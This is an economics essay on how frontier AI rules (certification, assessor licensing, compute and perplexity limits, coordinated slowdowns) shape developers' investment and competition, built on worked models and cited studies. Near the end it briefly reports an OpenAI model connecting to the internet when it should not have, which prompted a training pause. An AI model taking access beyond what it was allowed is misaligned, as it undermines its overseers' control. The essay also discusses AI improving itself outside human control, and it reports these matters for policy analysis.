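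Companies that combined a deeper EU presence with faster AI hiring had higher returns. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience. Differences in company size, foreign business or lobbying did not explain it. The paper attributes the higher returns to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that makes new EU rules easier to handle. Companies with this advantage that were expanding in AI also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a presence there.

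These results show relative gains, so they would look the same if the proposal lowered every company's value but hurt the experienced ones least. The advantage could also come from rivals' difficulties rather than greater customer trust, in which case the total value of AI products might not rise.

The 2021 proposal is also a poor stand-in for the rules that frontier developers now face. According to FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), the EU started planning the Act in 2020, before most people had heard of large language models, and added the duties for general-purpose models midway through the negotiations. Investors in April 2021 were reacting to a draft without those duties.

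*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176 percent over three days, or about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. The fall was smaller when a company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference, but a certificate might have had more effect, because passing an outside test is much stronger evidence of safety than mentioning a law.

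American evidence is more favorable. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan of the University of Illinois studied state and local AI laws, and Gies Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025) summarizes their results. Shareholders reacted well to laws against the misuse of AI, and the laws reduced companies' risk. In response to the laws, companies hired executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which made fines less likely. Lower risk can make raising money cheaper.

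An EU rule on a different subject had the opposite effect on share prices. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* found that shares of American companies exposed to the EU's sustainability reporting directive fell when the directive moved closer to becoming law. Investors seem to have demanded a higher return for holding them. Doing business in Europe exposed these companies to a new burden, whereas in the IMF paper a presence in Europe helped companies that were expanding in AI.

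### Where the extra money goes

Even if certification makes a model more valuable, the developer may not spend the gain on capability. It could hire more safety staff, build products for hospitals, or pay dividends. Dividends seem unlikely for now, at least at Anthropic, given its recent operating loss. The other two are more plausible, because a developer needs safety work to keep its certificate and needs specialized products to profit from it.

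Under the earlier formula, if customers pay 10 percent more for a certified model however capable it is, each improvement in capability also earns 10 percent more, and the best capability investment, K, rises from $100 billion to $121 billion. If the certificate instead brings in a fixed $10 billion from customers who would be satisfied with last year's model, profit rises by $10 billion and the best K stays the same. Hospitals that want a stable, tested product may well be closer to the second case. If each new model needs a new certificate, they might even prefer that the developer release fewer models.

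When money or skilled staff are limited, certification can reduce a developer's investment in capability while raising the company's value. Suppose a developer has only $100 billion to spend and needs $5 billion of it to earn a certificate that adds 10 percent to revenue. With the earlier revenue curve of 20√K, earning the certificate cuts capability spending by 5 percent, to $95 billion, but raises revenue from $200 billion to about $214 billion.

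The effect of certification on total investment also depends on how much revenue rivals lose. If certification adds 10 percent to one developer's revenue and takes 10 percent from an uncertified rival of the same size, their profit-maximizing spending changes from $100 billion each to $121 billion for the certified developer and $81 billion for the rival. Total spending rises by only 1 percent.

In a companion study of the American laws, Ciconte, Rozario and Urcan found evidence that value and innovation can move in different directions. The same kind of regulation that reduced companies' risk also reduced their innovation. They attributed much of the decline in innovation to inconsistent and uncertain rules, which made companies hesitate over projects that already had a high chance of failure. A certificate that every state accepted might reduce that hesitation.

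## Who can afford to enter, and how that changes total investment

A compliance cost that every developer must pay favors those that are already large. The $20 million bill in the earlier example was negligible for the largest developers but a tenth of a small developer's spending. A newcomer must also pay much of it before its first sale. Current laws exempt most small developers from the heavier duties, so this barrier to entry would matter most if every developer needed a license.

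### Rules that protect existing firms

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it holds back their competitors. Railroads, for example, gained from state limits on how much trucks could carry. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a license costs an established developer $20 million a year and keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 0.1 percent of the developer's $60 billion in annual sales, or $60 million. If half of that $60 million is profit, the developer keeps $30 million in profit and comes out $10 million ahead after paying for the license.

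Rules can also unintentionally favor existing developers, because legislators who know little about AI tend to copy what the leading companies already do, as in the state laws that passed. A newcomer that works differently may have to change its practices to comply. Amuse on X, a newsletter critical of parts of the FRONTIER Act, warns that such rules can treat one business model as the only responsible one.

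These theories explain why a company might want regulation, but they don't show any particular company's motive, because a developer that only wanted safer models would ask for many of the same rules.

### Higher profits and weaker competition

Protection from newcomers can raise or lower investment. Suppose an established developer with the earlier revenue curve of 20√K spends $100 billion and makes a profit of $100 billion. A license then keeps out a newcomer. If the newcomer's customers choose the best remaining model instead, capability becomes more valuable. A 5 percent rise in revenue at every level of spending would raise the most profitable K to about $110 billion.

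But some customers will stay with a licensed developer because they have few alternatives. Suppose its revenue becomes 25 + 19√K. It now earns $25 billion regardless of what it spends, and each improvement brings in 5 percent less than before. Its maximum profit rises to about $115 billion, while the K that produces that profit falls to about $90 billion.

Higher profits could still pay for more research at a company that is short of money, but the largest developers can raise money in other ways, as Anthropic did by selling shares in November.

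In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied the overall effect of competition on innovation in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Innovation peaked at a level of competition close to the median industry's. The pattern held when they used privatizations, European trade reforms and merger investigations to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

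Their explanation starts with two companies that are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year and the follower earns nothing. If competition is weak, level companies earn perhaps $4 billion each, so pulling ahead adds $6 billion and catching up adds $4 billion. If competition is fierce, level companies earn only $1 billion each, so pulling ahead adds $9 billion but catching up adds $1 billion. More competition therefore encourages level companies to innovate and discourages followers.

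In the model, the rates at which each kind of company innovates are

level company: n = √(h² + 2dπ) − h

follower: f = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

Here π is the leader's profit, d is the share of that profit that a level company gains by pulling ahead, and h is the rate at which followers catch up for free by copying. A higher d means more competition. With illustrative values of 0.16 for π and 0.2 for h, the model gives these results:

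| Competition (d) | Level company's innovation rate | Follower's innovation rate | Total steps forward per period, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.443 |
| 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.462 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.458 |

The total rises and then falls because competition also changes how long companies stay level with each other. When competition is weak, level companies have little reason to try to pull ahead, so most industries are level and more competition raises the total. When competition is strong, one company soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. With these values, though, the total varies by only about 4 percent, so even if the upside-down U is real, it could have little practical effect.

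The model fits frontier AI poorly. It has no newcomers, and its leader never does research, because the follower would immediately copy the leader's previous technology. Leading AI developers, however, spend heavily on research. The British evidence also comes mainly from patents. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they found the same shape in a much smaller sample, but it wasn't statistically significant.

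Still, the model implies that the easier copying is, the more competition an industry can have before innovation starts to fall. Rivals often match a frontier AI model within months, so a license that shielded established developers from competition would probably weaken their incentive to invest on balance.

### Staying below a threshold

Size thresholds protect small companies from compliance costs, but they give a company a reason to stay small. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies this in France, where a company with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

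The share of companies that innovate dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Such growth generally led to more innovation, but the increase was much smaller at companies with just under 50 employees.

They used these patterns and a model of the economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and cut total innovation by 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to small improvements, because a company that is going to cross the threshold prefers an innovation that takes it well past to one that leaves it just above.

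A frontier developer has less reason to keep its revenue below a legal threshold. Suppose that passing the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws costs a developer $20 million a year, and that it keeps 40 percent of extra sales as profit. It breaks even once revenue reaches $550 million. If its revenue doubles every year, it grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks. Only a developer that expected to stop growing near the threshold would gain much by staying below it.

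Spending is easier to hold back, because a budget slightly below the most profitable level reduces a developer's profit very little. Suppose a rule adds $20 million in yearly costs for developers that spend more than $1 billion. If revenue rises with the square root of spending, a developer that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.3 billion makes more profit by stopping at $1 billion. Some developers would therefore cut their spending by up to 23 percent to avoid a cost of about 2 percent of that spending. The rule would not change what much larger developers spend.

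*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that compute thresholds have a further weakness, because a developer can make a model more capable without using more training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. It is also unclear which compute counts toward the threshold, so a developer might leave out, for example, failed training runs or the compute it used to generate training data.

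Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Legislators would rarely need to update it, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It could also cover dangers that don't depend on any one model, such as an employee stealing a training method.

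Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily avoid the rule by splitting itself up to stay under the spending threshold, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and the frontier has too few companies for a split to go unnoticed. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders will miss many of the developers that matter. They admit that they have no very good answer to it.

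### What happened to venture investment under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers evidence on how a broad new rule affects young companies. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that the GDPR reduced venture investment in EU technology companies. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined which investors pulled back by comparing EU and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019, before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

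| Change in the number of EU deals, relative to American ones | Led by American investors | Led by EU investors |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | −21% | −13% |
| Start-ups that rely on data | −25% | −14% |
| Other start-ups | −15% | −9% |
| Start-ups raising money for the first time | −23% | −14% |
| Further deals by an earlier lead investor | −16% | −9% |

The overall fall in deals led by EU investors was at most weakly significant. The money in EU deals led by American investors fell by about 13 percent. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) estimates the total loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

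The effect shrank over time. The number of deals with American investors fell by as much as 26 percent in the first ten months, but by the end of 2019 the gap was about 15 percent. American investors had partly adapted by joining deals that Europeans led. The data end there, so they don't show whether the gap later closed.

A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. Deals with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in the data-dependent European industries. Both versions show a drop of roughly the same size.

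Neither version shows that total investment fell, because both measure changes in Europe relative to the United States. If an investor moves $10 million from a French start-up to a Californian one, the gap widens by $20 million and the total stays the same.

The results are also weak evidence about frontier training budgets. Most start-ups never train a frontier model. The average EU deal in the sample was worth $8.7 million, and Anthropic spent more than 1,000 times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. At that rate, it would take Anthropic about 15 days to spend the $1.6 billion that Europe lost in a year. The largest developers raise money from public markets and from technology companies that also sell them chips and cloud services, and these investors can afford lawyers to study a new rule. A drop in the number of start-ups could still reduce frontier investment indirectly,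 since many start-ups buy access to models.

### Whether assessors would compete

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, so joining that group would depend partly on how many assessors there are. Supporters expect there to be plenty. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, wants assessors to compete and keep improving their methods, and the government to revoke the licenses of those whose work fails. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects former AI engineers and insurance experts to start such firms, and argues that developers would avoid an assessor known to be slow or incompetent.

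Amuse on X warns that a few assessors could determine how fast the whole industry moves, and that a developer might wait months for a review and never learn why it failed. The newsletter recommends published waiting times, written reasons and the right to take evidence from one assessor to another. The bill requires a yearly government study of the assessor market, but the study could reveal a shortage only after the duty had begun.

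The market for assessors would be small. If six developers each needed ten assessors all year, four firms of 15 people could supply them. At AVERI's cost of about $464,000 per person, the developers would pay about $28 million in total. That expense would hardly matter to them, but losing one firm would remove a quarter of the capacity.

Shortages can also appear suddenly. Suppose one team can complete 12 reviews a year and requests arrive at random. With six requests a year, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one month. With 10 requests the wait is five months, and with 11 it is 11 months. Established developers could book their reviews early, leaving newcomers with the longest waits.

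The bill limits this danger for now, because only very large developers need a licensed assessor and the assessor can't veto a release. A company that had just crossed the threshold could still be fined for not hiring one. The critics' case would be much stronger if Congress later required a favorable opinion from the assessor before release, or extended the requirement to smaller companies.

Competition among assessors also creates a risk that developers, who choose and pay their assessors, may prefer a lenient one. Supporters expect the threat of losing a license to prevent this.

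### What companies and investors have asked for

OpenAI told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in September that it could support one part of the bill, mandatory independent verification, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already promised to bring in outside evaluators voluntarily, and Anthropic's own draft bill includes regular outside reviews. OpenAI also wants a federal framework that doesn't entrench established companies, and supports overriding state laws on the same frontier risks.

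David Sacks sees self-interest in these requests. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly that could slow down without the government's permission. He also argued that the evaluation group METR was not independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He said the two companies didn't need such evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier.

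The venture capital firm a16z, which campaigns for start-ups under the name "Little Tech", would prefer lawmakers to regulate how people use AI rather than how researchers develop it. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), writing for the firm in *The Evidence Gap*, argue that differing state laws favor well-funded companies. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about the burden on start-ups.

But regulating use wouldn't necessarily help smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a proposed Texas law that might have required a business to write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media. The bill would have imposed duties on developers, distributors and users, so it could have affected both AI start-ups and their customers.

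Each of these positions suits the business behind it, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford audits and already do much of the work audits require. Venture investors profit when new companies can challenge old ones cheaply. Smaller developers gain from high thresholds, although they may also want a trusted certificate to win customers who don't know them.

Some groups want to keep the industry from writing its own rules. The advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has instead proposed a self-regulating body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory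 Debt*, prefer a new public agency that would also promote competition. Companies would have less control over a public agency, but it would still need their technical knowledge, so the risk Stigler described would remain.

### Developers that give their models away

An open-weight developer may have little revenue to pay for compliance, because anyone can run its model without paying the developer. Certification also helps it less, because if a certificate makes an open model more attractive to hospitals, much of the extra money may go to the cloud companies that run it.

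Revenue thresholds protect some of these developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory with no sales could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the top tier, which requires both high revenue and high spending. King calls this a loophole and would place a laboratory in the top tier if it met either requirement. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so an open-weight laboratory inside a large technology company could reach the revenue threshold even if its models earned nothing.

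A laboratory that spent $10 billion could easily pay ten assessors. Satisfying them about an open release would be harder, because the laboratory couldn't monitor or switch off copies that other people had downloaded. A strict safety standard could therefore stop the release even if the laboratory could afford the assessment.

Fewer open releases would also affect other developers' investment. OpenAI says most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. Even so, a cheap open model limits what a closed developer can charge for its older models and gives it a reason to build better ones. With less of this competition, the closed developer would make higher profits but have less reason to improve its models.

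### A license worth protecting

Protection from competition may make companies more careful. An American bank's charter, its permission to operate, was worth a lot while the law limited competition, and the bank's owners would lose that value if it failed. In a 1990 study of large American banks, the economist Michael Keeley found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. As competition reduced the value of charters, banks took more risk.

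A revocable AI license could work the same way. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $2 billion by skipping two months of safety tests, but doing so adds a 1 percent chance of losing its license after an accident. If the license is worth $50 billion in future profits, the expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so skipping the tests is profitable. If the license is worth $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the developer should run the tests. The expected loss equals the gain when the license is worth $200 billion.

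The threat of losing a license works only if the developer believes it. A government might hesitate to close a company whose models run hospitals and military systems, and in 2026 it restored Anthropic's two models after 18 days. Competition weakens the threat further. If a developer expects to lose its customers unless it releases first, its future profits are small, so keeping the license is worth little. A license is also valuable partly because it keeps competitors out. That protection encourages caution, but it can also reduce the incentive to improve models.

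Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would hold the licenses, so they would have the most direct reason to protect them. In the small market described above, each of the four firms would earn about $7 million a year, far less than a developer might gain from a lenient opinion. More competition would leave each firm with less to lose. Fewer, richer assessors might be more careful, but newcomers would probably wait longer for an assessment.

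## Rules for one developer and rules for all

Frontier developers spend money partly to improve their models and partly to overtake one another. Overtaking matters because customers quickly move to newer models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones.

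If every developer spends another $1 billion and their ranking stays the same, customers get better models but no developer gains an advantage over the others. A rule that cuts this spending for everyone may therefore do developers little harm. If the rule applied to only one developer, that developer could lose many of its customers.

### A contest for one prize

A model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 makes the difference easier to see. Two companies compete for a prize of 100, which could stand for $100 billion in future profit. Each company chooses an amount of effort, x, and pays a cost, c, for each unit. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the first company's expected profit is

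100 · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁ · x₁

Each company adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. When both do this, their efforts are

x₁ = 100 · c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²

x₂ = 100 · c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)²

Effort here means the compute and research that go into capability. Each unit of effort costs 1 without regulation. Money spent is effort multiplied by its cost per unit, including compliance.

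| Rule | Effort | Money spent | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| First company's cost rises 20% | 20.7 and 24.8 | 24.8 and 24.8 | 45% and 55% | 20.7 and 29.8 |
| Both costs rise 20% | 20.8 and 20.8 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| First company's effort capped at 15 | 15 and 23.7 | 15 and 23.7 | 39% and 61% | 23.7 and 37.5 |
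| Both efforts capped at 15 | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 50% and 50% | 35 and 35 |

A cost increase for both companies cuts their capability effort by a sixth but leaves their profits unchanged. Each still spends 25, of which about 4 now goes to compliance. If only the first company's cost rises, it loses profit and its rival gains. The two companies still spend the same amount as each other, so an observer could not tell from their budgets alone that the first is falling behind.

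The 20 percent increase works like a tax on effort, and each company can still buy as much effort as it wants at the higher price. Under a cap, companies can't exceed a set level of effort, so they keep the money they would have spent above it. That makes a shared cap more attractive to the companies than a shared cost increase.

The unregulated rival doesn't speed up in this example, because it is already ahead once the first company slows down. It would speed up if the rule slowed a company that was ahead of it. Suppose the second company is less efficient and pays 1.5 per unit, so that the efforts are 24 and 16 without a rule. If the leader's cost rises by 20 percent, its effort falls to 20.6 and the follower's rises to 16.5. The follower has more reason to try because the race is closer, but total effort still falls.

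In the model, companies compete for a single prize of fixed size and choose their spending at the same time, with enough luck involved that the smaller spender sometimes wins. In practice, runners-up also earn money, and better AI models bring in new customers. If compliance made AI models less useful, the prize would shrink and a shared cost would no longer leave profits unchanged.

When luck matters less, a cap can even increase total spending. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed this in 1998 for contests in which the biggest spender always wins. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the follower. Without a cap, the follower often gives up, and the two companies together spend 28 on average. If a law caps each company at 19, it becomes worthwhile for the follower to match the leader, so both spend 19 and the total rises to 38. A cap of 10 would lower the total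 to 20. Frontier AI probably involves more luck than these contests, because a better training method can beat a larger budget.

### Races in which the winner may cause a disaster

Most published models of AI races are about safety rather than total investment. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave each team a fixed level of capability and let it choose how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. A disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's capabilities.

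When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between them, capped at 1. Hostility ranges from 0, when a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, when it gets nothing from a rival's win. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it were any more careful, the follower would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake.

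Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to work out the effect of a safety standard of 0.5, although they did not study regulation. If the standard applies only to the leader, the follower overtakes with a safety level just below 0.3, and a disaster becomes more likely than with no rule. If it applies to both, the follower can't lower its safety enough to overtake, and the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.7 and still win.

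Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argued in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that safer technology can also make racing worse. Suppose a company that joins a race has a 40 percent chance of winning 100 and a 50 percent chance of an accident that costs it 100. It would lose 10 on average, so it stays out. If better safety methods cut the chance of an accident to 30 percent, it would gain 10 on average, so it joins, and the chance that it causes an accident rises from zero to 30 percent. This happens only if fear of accidents was keeping the company out, which requires it to bear much of the cost of an accident itself.

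In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager modeled how companies divide their spending between safety and performance when compute becomes more expensive. When the companies are identical, a higher price improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. Otherwise, companies cut back on safety so much that a disaster becomes more likely. A rule that makes compute more expensive could therefore reduce investment in capabilities but increase the risk of disaster.

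In the same model, subsidies can also backfire. Subsidizing a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, although a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. None of the three papers estimates its model from data on real developers, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for predicting how often it would.

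### Moving a company, a data center or a product

A developer might avoid a national rule by leaving the country, but there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or main laboratory to escape an AI law. The closest example is Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. News reports linked the move to American limits on chip exports and on investment in Chinese AI. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training operation to move.

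Moving a data center helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where training takes place, as copyright law sometimes does. In 2025, Getty Images dropped part of its British lawsuit against Stability AI, a developer of image models, because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Requiring a license to train models could also encourage developers to train abroad if the requirement covered only domestic data centers. Most current AI rules depend instead on where the product is sold or used.

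Withholding a product from a market is easier than relocating development, because the developer doesn't have to move any researchers or computers. Meta's license for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, does not give companies based in the EU the right to use the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. European customers are still allowed to use products that other companies build with those models. Meta gave no reason in the license, but it had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation when it withheld similar models in 2024.

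In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung examined when companies would comply with EU rules worldwide, make a separate European version or leave the market. Leaving is expensive if the European market is large. Separate versions are expensive if the company must change something early in development and then maintain both.

Suppose a developer sells $5 billion a year in the EU and $40 billion elsewhere, and changing its model to comply with an EU rule reduces revenue by 2 percent wherever the changed model is sold. Selling the changed model everywhere would cost the developer $0.9 billion a year. If a separate European version costs $0.5 billion a year to maintain, the total loss is $0.6 billion, including $0.1 billion in lost EU sales, so the developer makes two versions. If the separate version costs $1 billion, the total loss is $1.1 billion,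 so the developer sells the changed model everywhere. Leaving the EU would cost more than any of these options, at $5 billion a year in lost sales.

A developer that withholds a product from one market to avoid a rule there can still end up investing less in research everywhere. Losing a ninth of revenue at every level of spending would cut the best K on the earlier curve from $100 billion to $79 billion, even if no researcher moved.

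### A rule for American developers only

American developers fear losing ground to China if only the United States slows down. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, developers linked to the Chinese government will pull ahead. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington seems to know how large a lead would be enough, so the argument could be used against any slowdown.

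Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American ones, for example by copying their training methods and training on their models' outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

ChinaTalk expects a limit on American compute or on the use of AI for research to cost the United States part of its lead, though probably not all of it. But a rule that only delays releases would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from while American research continued. That outcome depends on how much they learn from released models, because they could still learn from stolen secrets and talk between researchers during the delay.

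American developers would earn less during such a delay, although ChinaTalk notes that their lost sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. A delayed release could therefore reduce American investment without giving China the money to invest more.

### The proposals to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). The company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Such proof is difficult to provide for software.

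In September, Amodei went further and called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The proposal has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

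Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call on the day it appeared. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back their products, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Such an agreement might worry customers because, in the contest model, a shared cap raises each company's profit from 25 to 35 by letting the companies spend less on improving their products. The safety benefits might justify the loss to customers, but agreements between rivals are usually suspect under competition law. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

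Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as part of a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic's prospectus made most of the plan depend on other companies. According to thezvi, Anthropic promised the outside evaluators but treated the remaining steps as ones the whole industry would have to take. Thezvi also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself, so slowing down without them would endanger its main business plan.

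Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. By the earlier formula, Anthropic would lose about 8 percent of the next model's revenue if its release also slips by six weeks while rivals keep to their schedules.

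Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that these steps matter much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is finished. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

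OpenAI has also slowed down on its own. It paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them connected to the internet when it shouldn't have, and resumed 11 days later. According to Infobae, OpenAI admitted that the pause made it less competitive. Both companies will evidently accept a delay of days or weeks without waiting for their rivals to do the same, at least when they have a security problem to fix.

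In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law setting speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months, and each one makes its researchers 20 percent more productive than the last. A 14-day wait would reduce research output by about 1 percent, and a 90-day wait by about 8 percent. The developer could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule would cost it less revenue than a delayed release.

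A few hours after Amodei made his proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety improved, and developers would need adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that a common standard would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. But according to Infobae, the proposal didn't specify a first limit, a deadline or a referee.

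### How a limit on perplexity would redirect investment

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure for such limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers test the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. They then calculate the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

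loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and better predictions bring the loss closer to zero. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

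One big advantage of using the loss instead of a list of dangerous abilities is that a regulator doesn't have to know in advance what a better model will be able to do. But developers also improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture these gains.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that developers could use reinforcement learning to get around the limit. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

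| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would likewise have allowed most of the company's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict developers more today.

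How much money would move depends on whether reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on each, and a limit on perplexity means it can usefully spend only $25 billion on pretraining. If the two are perfect substitutes, the developer moves the other $25 billion to reinforcement learning and its capability investment stays at $100 billion.

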